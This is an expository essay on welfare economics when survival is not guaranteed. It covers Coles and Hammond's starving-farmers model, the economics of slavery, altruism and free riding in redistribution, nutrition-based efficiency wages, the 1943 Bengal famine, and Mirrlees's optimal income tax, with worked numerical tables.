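The model treats survival as an extra, indivisible good that a person either keeps or gives up. Its price is always zero because nobody can buy or sell the right to live, even though some people cannot afford the food they need to survive.

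An indivisible good breaks the convexity assumption behind the second welfare theorem. Suppose a person needs one unit of food to live and can then work two shifts. Convexity would require that the person could also work one shift on half a unit of food, the midpoint between this and eating nothing, but no one can survive on half a unit. Coles and Hammond get around this by assuming a *continuum* of people, a population so large that each person is negligible. The share of people who survive can then take any value between none and all, even though each person either lives or dies.

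They were not sure that Koopmans would have assumed that dying people can still eat, since he wrote of "instantaneous elimination". They thought this assumption more realistic, and their results depend on it. If dying people could not eat, extra food would be worthless to them, and the condition that everybody always wants a little more of something would fail.

### A hundred farmers

Their main example is an economy of small farmers who all grow the same crop. Suppose growing one unit of food takes one plot of land and one shift of labour. A farmer needs one unit of food to live and can work up to two shifts. Of every 100 farmers, 50 own no land and 50 own three plots each.

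The 150 plots can produce 150 units of food, and 100 people need only 100. The farmers could work 200 shifts in total, but the plots require only 150. Land therefore limits the harvest, and extra labour would not increase it.

Wages and rents are measured in units of food. Producers compete until they make no profit, so the wage for a shift and the rent for a plot add up to 1. If the wage were above 0.5, every landless farmer could earn more than one unit of food in two shifts. All 100 farmers would then live and offer 200 shifts for 150 plots, and the unemployed would push the wage down. If the wage were below 0.5, the landless could not stay alive even by working two shifts. The 50 landowners would be the only workers left and could farm only 100 of the 150 plots, so competition for labour would push the wage up.

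The wage must therefore be 0.5, which makes the rent 0.5 as well. The landowners work 100 shifts, and 25 landless farmers work the other 50. The remaining 25 landless farmers have no work and starve. Each landowner earns 1 from two shifts and 1.5 from three plots.

| Group | Farmers | Food each | Total food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowners | 50 | 2.5 | 125 |
| Landless, with work | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Landless, without work | 25 | 0 | 0 |

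The unemployed cannot get work by offering to do it for less, because 0.5 a shift is already the lowest wage a landless farmer can live on. All 50 are identical, so the model does not determine which 25 get the jobs. Coles and Hammond quote the economist Joan Robinson, who wrote in 1946 that the hidden hand always does its work, "but it may work by strangulation". They describe starvation here as the way the economy gets rid of its surplus labour.

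### Why no Pareto improvement exists

The survivors eat all 150 units of food. Every plot is already in use, so the harvest could not grow even if the 25 starving farmers were able to work. Any food for a starving farmer would have to come from a survivor. Each survivor cares only about his or her own food and would be worse off with less, so there is no Pareto improvement.

Saving the 25 would take 25 units of food. If the landowners shared the cost equally, each would have 2 units instead of 2.5, still twice what a person needs to live. This would not be a Pareto improvement, even though 25 people would live, because each landowner would lose half a unit of food.

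The first welfare theorem does not apply directly to this outcome, because the unemployed do not get the best they could afford at the going prices. At a wage of 0.5 they would like to work two shifts and buy one unit of food, but they cannot find the work. Coles and Hammond call the outcome a *compensated equilibrium*, in which nobody could be as well off for less money, but some people at the exact margin of survival may get less than the best they could afford.

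The same allocation is also an ordinary competitive equilibrium after transfers. Suppose the wage is 0 and the rent is 1, so each landowner receives 3 in rent. A government takes 0.5 from each landowner and gives 1 to each of 25 landless farmers. The landowners can now buy 2.5 units of food, the 25 recipients can buy 1, and the other 25 can buy nothing because the wage is 0. The 75 survivors supply exactly the 150 shifts that the land needs. Everybody does the best they can at these prices, so the allocation is efficient by the first theorem.

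The example assumes that farmers do not value leisure. If the landowners did, some of them would work less at a wage of 0.5, and more of the landless would find jobs. Coles and Hammond suggest that leisure may be a luxury that poor farmers cannot afford, but this is less convincing for landowners who eat two and a half times what they need. However, Coles and Hammond report essentially the same results from another model, in which people choose how much to work.

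### Why the starving cannot block the outcome

A group of people can *block* an allocation if they could all do better by leaving the market and using only what they own. The *core* is the set of allocations that no group can block. People who starve in an allocation can block it only if what they own would make them all better off, even if they have nothing to lose by leaving.

The 25 starving farmers also can't do better by leaving, because they own no land and could grow nothing even as a group. The same would be true of all 50 landless farmers together. To do better, they would need landowners in the group, and the landowners would have to gain too.

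Suppose two landowners and one starving farmer leave the market. They have six plots and can work six shifts, so they can grow six units of food. The farmer needs one unit to live, which leaves 2.5 for each landowner. That is what the landowners had before, so they have no reason to leave. Adding more landless farmers would mean more people to feed and no more food, while having fewer would leave some of the land idle. The landowners could do better only if the farmer accepted less than one unit, but then the farmer would die and could not work.

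Coles and Hammond prove in general that every competitive equilibrium is in the core, whether or not everybody survives. Under further assumptions, the core contains only competitive equilibria. They write that the starving "can only hope for non-market remedies".

### Other distributions of land

People starve in this economy only if there is more labour than the land can use. If the 100 farmers had 250 plots instead of 150, there would be too few workers to farm them all. Land would be free, so it would make no difference who owned it. The wage would be 1, and everybody would work two shifts and eat 2 units of food.

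With 150 plots, the distribution of land determines who dies. Coles and Hammond distinguish three cases, and each row of the table illustrates one.

| Who owns the 150 plots | Wage | Rent | Who starves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 own none, 50 own 3 each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 of the 50 landless |
| Holdings spread evenly from 0 to 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | The 25 with less than 0.75 plots |
| 20 own none, 80 own 1.875 each | 0 | 1 | All 20 landless |

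When holdings are spread evenly, some farmers who own land starve too. A farmer with 0.75 plots can earn 0.4 from labour and 0.6 from rent, which is just enough to survive. A farmer with 0.5 plots could earn only 0.8 by working both shifts, which is too little, so this farmer rents out the land, eats the 0.4 units that the rent buys, and starves.

When 80 farmers own 1.875 plots each, only those who could have fed themselves without trading survive. The 80 landowners can supply 160 shifts, more than the land needs, so labour has no value and the landless have nothing to sell. More people own land than when 50 farmers own three plots each, and fewer people die. But every landless farmer starves, whereas half of the landless survive with 50 owners because the larger landowners need to hire labour.

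These last two outcomes are ordinary competitive equilibria. Nobody who starves could have afforded to survive at the going prices, except the negligible number of farmers with exactly 0.75 plots. The first welfare theorem therefore applies without any transfers.

### The two theorems without guaranteed survival

The first theorem still holds if some people die, as Hammond notes, because its proof doesn't assume that people survive. It is harder to show that an equilibrium exists for the theorem to apply to.

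To prove that a competitive equilibrium exists, Coles and Hammond assume, among other things, that people's needs differ enough that only a negligible share of the population is at the exact margin of survival at any given prices. The example with 50 identical landless farmers violates this condition because all of them are at the margin when the wage is 0.5. At that wage, there is work for only half of them.

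Their second theorem first establishes that every Pareto optimal allocation is a compensated equilibrium after suitable lump-sum transfers. To show that it is also an ordinary competitive equilibrium, they add conditions that rule out cases like Arrow's exceptional one. The main condition is that no group is so well off that it could gain nothing from everybody else's resources. Under this test, the group may not push survivors below subsistence by taking their resources.

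Under these conditions, a market can produce a Pareto optimal allocation in which everybody lives or one in which some people die, depending on the transfers.

Coles and Hammond also give conditions under which everybody survives in every competitive equilibrium. Roughly, for any division of the population into two groups, each group must be able to supply something that would benefit the other while keeping its own members alive. This does not require people to be self-sufficient, as the survival assumption does, but the landless farmers still do not meet the condition. If everybody were alive, there would be 50 more shifts of labour than the land could use, so the landowners would gain nothing from another worker who had to be fed.

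### Land reform, a tax on rent and a food subsidy

Coles and Hammond show that a government could prevent all the deaths in their example, for example by dividing the land equally. Each farmer would have 1.5 plots, work 1.5 shifts and eat 1.5 units of food, without having to trade. The survival assumption would then be true. Each former large landowner would eat one unit less than before.

The government could instead leave the land with its owners, tax rent at two-thirds and share the revenue equally among all 100 farmers. With everybody alive, there are 200 shifts of labour for 150 plots, so the wage falls to 0 and the rent rises to 1. The tax raises 100 units of food, or one per farmer. A landowner receives 3 in rent, pays 2 in tax and gets 1 back, leaving 2. A landless farmer gets 1.

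No policy that keeps everybody alive could leave the landowners with more than this on average, because the 50 landless farmers need at least 50 of the 150 units, which leaves at most 100 for the 50 landowners. The tax cannot shrink the harvest, because the amount of land is fixed and owners gain nothing by leaving it idle. In this model, the tax therefore works like a lump-sum transfer. The government could achieve the same result by buying food with the revenue and giving everybody one unit. It could not raise the money by taxing wages, since wages are zero when everybody lives.

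A food subsidy sounds similar, but it saves nobody. Suppose food costs 1 in money, and the government offers to pay half the price of every unit. It covers the cost with a two-thirds tax on rent, the same rate as before. There is then an equilibrium in which the following happens:

- Sellers charge 2 for a unit of food, so buyers still pay 1 after the subsidy.
- The wage stays at 0.5, and competition for land raises the rent from 0.5 to 1.5.
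- The tax takes 1 of the rent on each plot, so landowners keep 0.5, as they did before.
- The subsidy costs 1 on each of 150 units of food, and the tax raises 1 on each of 150 plots.

Every farmer has the same income as before and pays the same price for food, so 25 still starve. The harvest cannot grow, and the subsidy only raises the price sellers receive. Landowners collect this increase as higher rent, and the government takes it back in tax. A tax on wages, or on both wages and rent, would have the same result.

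This result depends on the fixed proportions of land and labour. If producers could grow more food on a plot by using more labour, taxes on land and labour would affect how much of each they used, and the subsidy could change the outcome. The example therefore shows that a government can spend a large sum on cheaper food without feeding one more person, but it does not prove that food subsidies are useless in general.

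Coles and Hammond say the main limitation of their model is that it is static. Everybody trades once, and either has enough to live or does not. In reality people die of malnutrition gradually, often from diseases that hunger has left them unable to resist, so there is no sharp line at one unit of food. Coles and Hammond believe a dynamic model would not greatly change what theirs implies about the existence and efficiency of equilibrium, but they do not build one. Their model also cannot be used to study the question, associated with Thomas Malthus, of whether keeping more people alive today would leave too many to feed tomorrow.

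### An economy with slavery

The landless farmers own their labour, but Bergstrom (1971), in *On the Existence and Optimality of Competitive Equilibrium for a Slave Economy*, considered an economy in which some people do not. He showed how to extend Arrow and Debreu's methods to prove that an equilibrium exists in a market with slavery. His paper is one of three that Coles and Hammond credit with giving up the survival assumption before they did.

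In an economy with slavery, the labour of enslaved people is part of their owners' endowments. The proof of the first welfare theorem does not depend on who owns what, so slavery does not by itself make an equilibrium inefficient. But the theorem requires a price for everything that people care about, and enslaved people care about their freedom. If they could buy it on terms that left their owners no worse off, but nobody let them, the outcome would not be Pareto optimal.

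Suppose Ada owns Ben, whose work produces 10 loaves. She keeps 8 and gives him the 2 he needs to live. If Ben would produce 12 loaves as a free man with no more effort, he could give Ada 9 and keep 3. Both would be better off, so keeping him enslaved is inefficient. Now suppose instead that Ben can produce 10 loaves only by working as hard as Ada makes him work, and that he values freedom only because he could work less. If he worked less, he would produce less bread, and either Ada would get fewer than 8 loaves or Ben would starve, so his enslavement is Pareto optimal.

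Bergstrom looked for evidence on this question in the American South. The economic historians Alfred Conrad and John Meyer had calculated that, just before the Civil War, the price of a slave about equalled the present value of the slave's labour. They inferred that ordinary economic forces were unlikely to end slavery. Bergstrom replied that the calculation showed only that the market in slaves worked well. He argued that slavery's economic viability depended on whether owners could profit from the birth of a slave, and whether a freed adult could earn more than enough to repay his or her market price. He found that an enslaved infant had a positive value to the owner. He also found, on what he called spotty evidence, that freed adults could often have repaid their price. If they could have done so and still had enough to live on, freeing them on credit could have benefited both them and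 their owners.

Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, argue that slavery was enormously inefficient, but they use "efficient" in a different sense. They measure *aggregate economic surplus*, the value of everything produced minus all the costs of producing it, including the costs to enslaved people. In one of their calculations, an enslaved person produced $60 a year, received $30 of it and bore costs worth $420. Emancipation reduced output to $40 a person but removed those costs. They estimate that the gain was equivalent to a 4% to 35% rise in the productivity of the whole US economy, depending mostly on how the costs of enslavement are valued.

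A gain in surplus need not be a Pareto improvement. On these figures, emancipation without compensation cost an owner $30 a year for each person freed. If freed people had paid the owner that $30 out of their $40, they would have had $10 a year to live on, a third of what they received under slavery. Slavery could therefore destroy far more value than the owners gained, even when its victims could not have afforded to compensate the owners for their freedom.

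*A Microeconomic Analysis of Slavery* and similar work compare the two labour systems by profits and labour costs.

*Microeconomic Analysis* relates the price of slaves to the return on capital. *Can Economics Rank Slavery Against Free Labor In Terms of Efficiency?* argues that the Pareto criterion cannot rank slavery against free labor. The looser Kaldor–Hicks criterion, which tests whether the winners from a change could compensate the losers, cannot rank them either. Both criteria start from a given assignment of property rights and provide no way to rank one assignment against another.

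Hornbeck and Logan base their larger estimates on the value that people place on avoiding a risk of death, scaled to the income of free workers. This treats enslaved people as the owners of their own lives. An estimate based on what enslaved people could have paid for their freedom would be close to zero, because the law gave almost everything they produced or owned to someone else.

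## When is letting people starve inefficient?

In Coles and Hammond's example, 25 landless farmers starve and the outcome is still efficient, because their deaths do not make the survivors worse off. The survivors do not care about them, the land is fully in use without their labour, and their hunger causes no disease or disorder. If any of these assumptions is false, feeding the hungry may leave everybody better off, in which case letting them starve is inefficient.

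### When the rich care about the poor

In *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, Hochman and Rodgers (1969) assumed that one person's utility can depend on another's income. In their example, Mutt earns $10,000 a year and Jeff earns $3,000. If Mutt is happier when Jeff has more, a transfer from Mutt to Jeff may be a Pareto improvement. Economists usually assume instead that a transfer to the poor is only a loss to whoever pays for it. Hochman and Rodgers objected that this makes private charity look irrational and government redistribution look like "legalized Robin Hood activity".

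Suppose a rich person and a poor person share 100 units of food. The poor person cares only about their own food. The rich person's utility is ln x + 0.25 ln y, where x is the rich person's food and y is the poor person's. A little extra food adds 1/x per unit to this utility if the rich person gets it, and 0.25/y per unit if the poor person does. Giving food away therefore makes the rich person better off as long as y is less than a quarter of x, which is true until the rich person has 80 units and the poor person has 20.

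Every split that leaves the poor person with less than 20 is inefficient. For example, both people prefer (80, 20) to (90, 10), where the first number is the rich person's share. Every split that gives the poor person 20 or more is efficient, because a further gift would make the rich person worse off. The Pareto criterion therefore does not rank (80, 20) against (50, 50).

The Pareto criterion does not even determine how large the gift should be when the starting point is (90, 10). The rich person prefers (67, 33) to (90, 10), though not to (80, 20). Moving from (90, 10) to either (80, 20) or (67, 33) is a Pareto improvement, and both outcomes are efficient. Hochman and Rodgers make the same point by showing that a transfer larger than Mutt would have chosen can still leave him better off than no transfer.

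The number 0.25 describes only how the rich person ranks the splits, so it isn't an interpersonal comparison. Replacing the rich person's utility with any strictly increasing function of it would leave the floor at 20. Hochman and Rodgers could therefore argue for redistribution without a *social welfare function*, a rule that ranks outcomes for a group based on its members' utilities.

If the rich person multiplies ln y by a instead of 0.25, the floor is 100a/(1 + a).

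| Rich person's concern for the poor person (a) | Least the poor person gets in an efficient split |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 33 |
| 1 | 50 |

The formula does not include what the poor person needs. If that person needs 30 units to live, it can be efficient for a rich person with a = 0.25 to let them starve. Only a concern of about 0.43 or more would rule this out. If there were 1,000 units to share, the floor at a = 0.25 would be 200, even if the poor person could live well on 30.

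Some donors care specifically about whether a person lives, and might pay for all 30 units, or for none if the price seemed too high. The poor person's need would then affect the cost of saving them, but the outcome would still depend on how much the donor was willing to pay.

Sympathy for the poor does not always make it inefficient to let them starve. Hochman and Rodgers point out that Mutt may care about Jeff and still always value a dollar of his own more than another dollar for Jeff. No transfer from Mutt to Jeff would then be a Pareto improvement, however poor Jeff was.

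### Why donations fall short

A single rich person can give away as much as they like. Suppose instead that ten rich people have 10 units each, the poor person has nothing, and each rich person has the same utility function as before. An efficient outcome still requires at least 20 units for the poor person. If each donor gives 2, the poor person has 20 and each donor keeps 8. But any one donor would be better off keeping all 10, since the poor person would still have 18, so every donor has a reason to stop giving.

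If each donor gives only what is best for them given what the others give, the poor person gets about 2.4 units in total. All eleven people would prefer each donor to give 2. Economists call this problem *free riding*. It arises because relief for the poor is a *public good* among the donors. Each donor benefits when the poor person eats, whether or not they paid for the food.

With enough donors, even very weak sympathy can make letting people starve inefficient. Waldmann (2007), in *The Simple Analytics of Progressive Income Redistribution*, considers people who give the well-being of strangers 0.00001 times the weight of their own. Suppose each of a million people values a dollar for a hungry stranger at 0.00001 of a dollar for themselves. None of them would give a dollar alone, but if they all gave one, each would pay $1 for a million dollars of relief, which they would value at $10.

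Hochman and Rodgers conclude that people may vote to tax themselves to help the poor, just as they do to fund other public goods. In one of their examples, five people earn from $1,000 to $5,000, and each gives everyone poorer than them 5% of the difference between their incomes. The person earning $5,000 pays $500, or 10% of income, and the person earning $2,000 pays $50, or 2.5%. These transfers amount to a progressive tax, and justifying it doesn't require comparing one person's gain with another's loss.

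The example assumes that everybody has the same tastes. Hochman and Rodgers acknowledge that an actual tax would also fall on people who do not care about the poor, and these people would only lose from it. Letting people starve can therefore be inefficient even when the tax that would prevent it is not a Pareto improvement. A tax that harmed nobody would have to exempt people who are indifferent to the poor, which would give everybody a reason to claim indifference.

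Hochman and Rodgers also compared their model with estimates for the United States in 1960. In the model, the poorest families gain the most, but in the estimates, families with incomes below $2,000 gained an average of $441 from all taxes and public spending, less than the $1,110 gained by those with incomes between $2,000 and $2,999. The estimates suggest that sympathy for the poor was not the only influence on the budget, but they are weak evidence because they required rough guesses about who benefits from public services such as defence.

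### Feeding people so that they can work

Hunger also makes people less able to work. Most of the food people eat only maintains their bodies. Ray and Streufert (1990), in *Dynamic Equilibria with Unemployment Due to Undernourishment*, cite an estimate that the most active male farm worker needs 2,600 calories a day for maintenance and only 900 for work. A worker who eats somewhat too little can therefore lose most of his capacity to work, and an employer might profit by feeding him better.

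Partha Dasgupta and Debraj Ray used this fact to explain unemployment in poor countries. *Malnutrition and Poverty Traps* (Dasgupta, 2015) gives a simple version of the theory. Below some level of food a person can do no work, and above it each extra unit of food adds less work than the one before. Suppose someone who eats I units of food can do √(I − 1) tasks, and someone who eats 1 unit or less can do none.

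| Food eaten | Tasks done | Food per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Each task costs the employer the least when the worker eats 2 units of food. Economists call this amount the *efficiency wage*, where "efficiency" refers to the cost per task. An unemployed person with no other food cannot get a job by offering to work for 1.25 units, because each task would then cost the employer more.

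Suppose a landlord owns all the land and there are two landless workers. The first task on the land produces 4 units of food, the second adds 1.5, and further tasks add nothing. The landlord pays one worker 2 units for one task and keeps the other 2. Hiring the second worker would cost 2 and add only 1.5, so the second worker starves despite being identical to the first.

This outcome is efficient because the second worker cannot produce enough to cover their own food, so feeding them would mean somebody else had to go without. Dasgupta and Ray proved in 1986 that the competitive equilibria of their model are Pareto optimal, even when they include malnutrition and involuntary unemployment. Employers already have a reason to feed anybody who would produce more than their food is worth, so the people left unemployed are those who would not.

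Land reform can nevertheless raise output. Suppose the government gives each of the two workers a fifth of the land and leaves the landlord with three-fifths. Both workers now work, and competition sets the pay for a task at 1.5, the amount the second task adds to output. Of the 5.5 units produced, 3 go to wages and 2.5 to rent. Each worker gets 1.5 in wages and 0.5 in rent, which is just enough food for one task.

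| | Landlord | First worker | Second worker | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| After the reform | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 5.5 |

Output rises by more than a third and nobody starves, but the landlord loses half a unit. The reform is therefore not a Pareto improvement, and both allocations are efficient. The second worker could not compensate the landlord, because that worker eats 2 units and adds only 1.5.

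In *Inequality as a Determinant of Malnutrition and Unemployment*, Dasgupta and Ray (1987) reached a general version of this result. If a country's total assets are neither large nor small, some redistributions that make ownership more equal raise output and reduce both unemployment and undernourishment. Wages alone can feed everybody if assets are large enough, but equal shares may leave nobody fit to work if assets are too small. Dasgupta illustrates the nobody-fit-to-work case with two people in a boat that carries enough food for one. If they share the food equally, both die. He recommends tossing a coin for it instead. Equal sharing is inefficient here because both people should prefer an even chance of living to certain death.

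Dasgupta and Ray concluded in *Inequality, Malnutrition and Unemployment*, an earlier version of their work, that equality and higher output need not conflict. Ray and Streufert go further and write that their result contradicts the usual trade-off between equity and efficiency. By "efficiency" they mean total output. The landlord's loss does not affect that claim, but it prevents the reform from being a Pareto improvement.

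Ray and Streufert extended the theory to people who gain or lose weight over time and can buy and sell land. They found that the same total amount of land can support one lasting equilibrium in which everybody works and eats well, or others in which many people are unemployed and undernourished, depending on how the land was distributed at the start. Small land reforms may not be enough to move an economy out of a bad equilibrium.

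Ray and Streufert's model does not allow borrowing, which may make some of the bad equilibria inefficient. Suppose the wage is high enough to keep a healthy worker healthy but too low to restore someone who is already emaciated. A loan of food could make that person fit to work, and the lender could be repaid from later wages, so both would gain. Ray and Streufert exclude such loans partly because a borrower who has already eaten has little incentive to repay.

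### Disease, crime and removal

Starvation can also harm people who have enough to eat. In 1943 a famine struck Bengal, then a province of British India. The official inquiry estimated about 1.5 million deaths, but Sen (1981) argues in *Poverty and Famines* that the inquiry's own method gives about three million. Many of the victims died in epidemics of cholera, malaria and smallpox. Deaths peaked in December 1943, after the worst of the starvation had passed.

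*'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'* (Ó Gráda, 2010) describes a cholera outbreak in Calcutta that May and a considerable rise in petty crime by July. Leo Amery, the minister in London responsible for India, made an argument of this kind when he asked the war cabinet for food shipments, warning that conditions in Bengal threatened military supplies and the morale of troops.

If 10,000 townspeople could prevent an epidemic by each giving one unit of food to the hungry, and each would give up to three units to avoid it, feeding the hungry would be a Pareto improvement, although each townsperson would still prefer to leave the giving to the others.

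But the townspeople may have a cheaper way to protect their health than feeding the hungry. By October 1943, an estimated 100,000 or more starving and sick people were in Calcutta, most of them from the countryside. The government passed an ordinance to remove them to homes and camps outside the city. Sen reports the allegation that it was firmer in removing them than in providing relief. If removing hungry people protects a city for less than it would cost to feed them, residents who care only about their own health have no reason to pay for the food, and letting the hungry starve somewhere else may be efficient.

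### Was there enough food in Bengal?

The official inquiry blamed the famine mainly on a shortage of rice. A cyclone, floods and a crop disease had damaged the winter harvest of 1942, and Japan's occupation of Burma had cut off imports. Sen tested this explanation by adding up harvests and net imports for each year. By this measure, the rice supply in 1943 was about 5% below the average of the previous five years but 13% above the supply in 1941, when there was no famine. Even after Sen included wheat, allowed for population growth and chose assumptions that favoured the official view, the food supply per person in 1943 was about 9% higher than in 1941.

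Sen's own explanation uses *entitlements*. For someone who sells labour or goods, the food entitlement is the most food they can get by selling what they have. A labourer who can sell q days of work at a daily wage of w, when food costs p per unit, can buy at most qw/p units of food. This can be less than the labourer needs even if the harvest is normal.

In Bengal, the amount of rice that many workers could buy with their earnings fell very quickly. Between December 1941 and May 1943, the daily wage of an unskilled man in the district of Birbhum rose by 35%, while the price of rice rose to more than five times its earlier level, so a day's work bought only 24% as much rice as before. By the summer of 1943, a barber could buy less than a fifth as much rice with the price of a haircut as in December 1941. Fishermen, transport workers, farm labourers and craftsmen were among the worst affected.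 Rice growers were better protected because they had rice to eat or sell. In Calcutta, government and business schemes guaranteed food to more than a million employees and their dependants.

Sen's figures, if they are right, suggest that a different distribution could have kept many more people alive, just as dividing 150 units of food equally would have saved all 100 farmers in Coles and Hammond's example. They do not prove that the outcome was inefficient, because more rice for the labourers would have meant less for somebody else, unless it came from waste or additional supplies. Coles and Hammond show that entitlement failures do not by themselves cause Pareto inefficiency, and so reject the idea that such failures are market failures in the normal sense.

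Later work has largely supported Sen's position, according to *The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food*, but some researchers, including the economist Peter Bowbrick, still think the shortage was real. Nobody carried out a sample survey of Bengal's rice crop until after the famine, and Bowbrick thinks the official estimates could have been wrong by more than 20%. An error of that size would be larger than the difference Sen found between 1941 and 1943.

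Bowbrick also doubts that better-paid groups ate enough extra rice to cause a famine. In *Professor Sen's explanations examined*, he calculates that total demand would have risen by only 1.8% if a tenth of the population had increased its consumption from 14 to 17 ounces a day. That could still be serious if the extra food came entirely from another tenth of the population with average diets, who would lose 18% of their food.

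Officials in 1943 often blamed hoarders. In June the government organised a search of houses and villages for hidden rice, but *The Bengal Famine* reports that the searchers found too little to last until the November harvest. Ó Gráda quotes a government memorandum that put the stocks in the districts at just over 300,000 tons, about twelve days' consumption for the province. He adds that only 43 of the 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July concerned rice. If traders had been holding back large amounts, the real price of rice should have fallen very low when they sold them after the next good harvest, but in early 1944 it was about the same as two years earlier.

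Ó Gráda's evidence makes large-scale hoarding unlikely and suggests that Bengal had little food to spare. Normal rice production provided less than 2,000 calories a day for an adult man. More food would have had to come from outside, but on 24 September the war cabinet refused to divert ships to carry grain before the next Indian harvest. Amery wrote in his diary that, from the point of view of the war, Winston Churchill might be right that "the starvation of anyhow under-fed Bengalis is less serious than sturdy Greeks".

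Sending food left fewer ships to carry military supplies. If the people who controlled the ships cared little about the victims and did not expect the famine to harm the war effort, refusing to send food may have been Pareto optimal and still a terrible decision.

### Markets that worked badly

The evidence of inefficiency is stronger for trade within India. Neighbouring provinces restricted food exports to Bengal. Ó Gráda reports that in early June 1943 a maund of rice (about 82 pounds) cost 30.5 rupees wholesale in one Bengali market, 18 in Purnea in neighbouring Bihar, and 6.25 in Larkana in more distant Sind. Unless moving a maund from Larkana to Bengal cost more than about 24 rupees, a seller in Larkana and a buyer in Bengal could both have gained from trade. Consumers in Sind would have faced higher prices, but the gains might have been enough to compensate them.

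The central government planned for Bengal to receive 370,000 tons of rice from the rest of India in the year from December 1942. In the first seven months, Bengal received 44,000 tons.

Freer trade would have lowered the price of rice in Bengal, but perhaps not by enough to prevent starvation. In June 1943 a day's work in Birbhum bought 26% as much rice as in December 1941. At the price in Purnea, which was about two-fifths lower, a day's work would have bought about 44% as much. Labourers who lived close to subsistence in 1941, or who could not find work in 1943, might still have starved.

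Mistaken forecasts can cause inefficiency too. Suppose traders expect a flood to ruin the next harvest, so they hold back rice to sell afterwards. If the harvest turns out well, they have to sell that rice for less than hungry people would have paid during the shortage. With a better forecast they would have sold more earlier, and both they and their customers could have gained.

Better forecasts and easier trade would lower the price where and when rice is scarcest. They would do less for a landless labourer whom the flood had put out of work, because a person with no wages and nothing to sell cannot buy rice even at a lower price.

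## Can distribution be left to taxes and transfers?

Economists often infer from the second welfare theorem that markets and laws should aim at efficiency, and that the government should deal with fairness by moving money between people. The theorem supports this advice only if the transfers are lump-sum, meaning that people can't change the amount they pay or receive by changing what they do. A government that wants to take more from people who could earn a lot must therefore know who they are, and they have a reason not to reveal their earning ability.

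### Two workers and a planner

Suppose Ada can make 10 units of food in an hour and Ben can make 2. Each can work for up to one hour and values an hour of leisure at one unit of food, so working for an hour and eating 6 units is as good for either of them as not working and eating 5. There are many people like Ada and equally many like Ben, so one person who pretends to be less able does not noticeably change the totals.

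The food a person makes in an hour is worth more than the leisure lost, so efficiency requires everybody to work the full hour. Each pair then makes 12 units. A planner who knew each person's maximum output could order them to produce it and divide the 12 units in any way.

Now suppose the planner sees only what people produce, and promises 6 units to everyone who makes either 10 or 2. If Ada makes 10, she loses an hour, which leaves her with the equivalent of 5 units. If she makes 2, she loses only 0.2 hours and is left with 5.8. Everybody like Ada will therefore make 2. Each pair will produce 4 units instead of 12, and the planner cannot keep the promise.

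Ada will keep making 10 only if her food a and Ben's food b satisfy a − 1 ≥ b − 0.2. Since a + b = 12, Ben can have at most 5.6.

| Ada's food | Ben's food | Ada's utility if she makes 10 | Ada's utility if she makes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 4 | 7 | 3.8 |
| 6.4 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.8 |

Letting Ben work less would not help him. For each unit he did not make, the most he could receive would fall by 0.55 units, while the leisure he gained would be worth only 0.5 units.

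In 1979 the economist Peter Hammond proved a general result of this kind, which he describes in *Abstracts of Articles and Research Papers* as characterising every scheme in a large economy that gives no individual a reason to lie. Each such scheme amounts to letting people choose from a set of options that does not depend on their own characteristics. The scheme in the third row of the table passes this test, because everyone may choose either to make 10 and eat 6.4 or to make 2 and eat 5.6. A lump-sum tax on ability fails, because Ada and Ben would face different options.

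People can also hide goods. If the government in the bread and cloth example cannot see what Ada owns, she can conceal some loaves and eat them. Hammond (2016) proposes a market procedure for this situation in *Designing a strategyproof spot market mechanism with many traders*. It takes twenty-two steps and assumes infinitely many traders. He notes that with finitely many traders, a procedure that never rewards lying can guarantee efficiency only by choosing allocations that give nearly everything to one person or a small group.

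### What an income tax costs

The planner could raise Ben's food from 2 to 5.6 without losing any output because there were only two kinds of worker, with a wide gap between them. Mirrlees (1971), in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, studied a population with a range of skills. In his model, everyone has the same tastes, and the government sees incomes but cannot tax skill directly. It chooses how much people may consume at each level of income. Narrowing the difference in consumption between two incomes weakens the incentive to earn the higher one.

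A flat tax shows the effect. Suppose work becomes more tiring as the day goes on, so that a person needs 5h² units of food to make up for working h hours. Without a tax, Ada works for an hour and Ben for 12 minutes. The government taxes all output at one rate and shares the revenue equally.

| Tax rate | Output per pair | Ada's food | Ben's food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.4 | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 7.8 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
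| 50% | 5.2 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 75% | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

A 50% tax more than triples Ben's food, but it halves output. With only two skill levels, the government could do better by again offering two fixed bundles, which could move 2.3 units from each Ada to each Ben without losing any output. A range of skills makes this much harder, because every worker can then imitate somebody only slightly less able.

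Mirrlees calculated the best tax schedule for several cases. The figures below come from one of the more egalitarian cases, in units in which an average worker could make 0.40 by working all the time. The last column shows what people would consume if the government could tax skill directly.

| Place in the skill ranking | Consumption under the best income tax | Consumption if the government could tax skill |
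|---|---|---|
| Least skilled | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 10% from the bottom | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Middle | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 10% from the top | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1% from the top | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Under the income tax, the least skilled get little more than a third of what they would get under a tax on skill, and average consumption is about a sixth lower.

The better allocation cannot be achieved because it would leave skilled people worse off than unskilled ones. Stiglitz (1987), in *Pareto Efficient and Optimal Taxation and the New New Welfare Economics*, explains why with a simpler model. If a person's utility is the benefit of consumption minus the burden of work, a planner who maximises total utility gives everyone the same consumption and makes skilled people work longer, because their hours produce more. Skilled people would then have no reason to reveal their skill.

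Mirrlees admitted that he had expected his analysis to support high tax rates on the rich, but it did not. The best schedules were close to a flat tax combined with a payment to everybody, and he concluded that the income tax is much less effective at reducing inequality than people had often thought. This conclusion depends heavily on his assumptions. When he assumed a much wider spread of skills, the best tax rates were high and more than a quarter of people did no work. He also assumed that anybody who wants a job can find one, and he did not want his results about the lowest incomes applied where this is false. Coles and Hammond's starving farmers, who wanted work and could not get it, are such a case.

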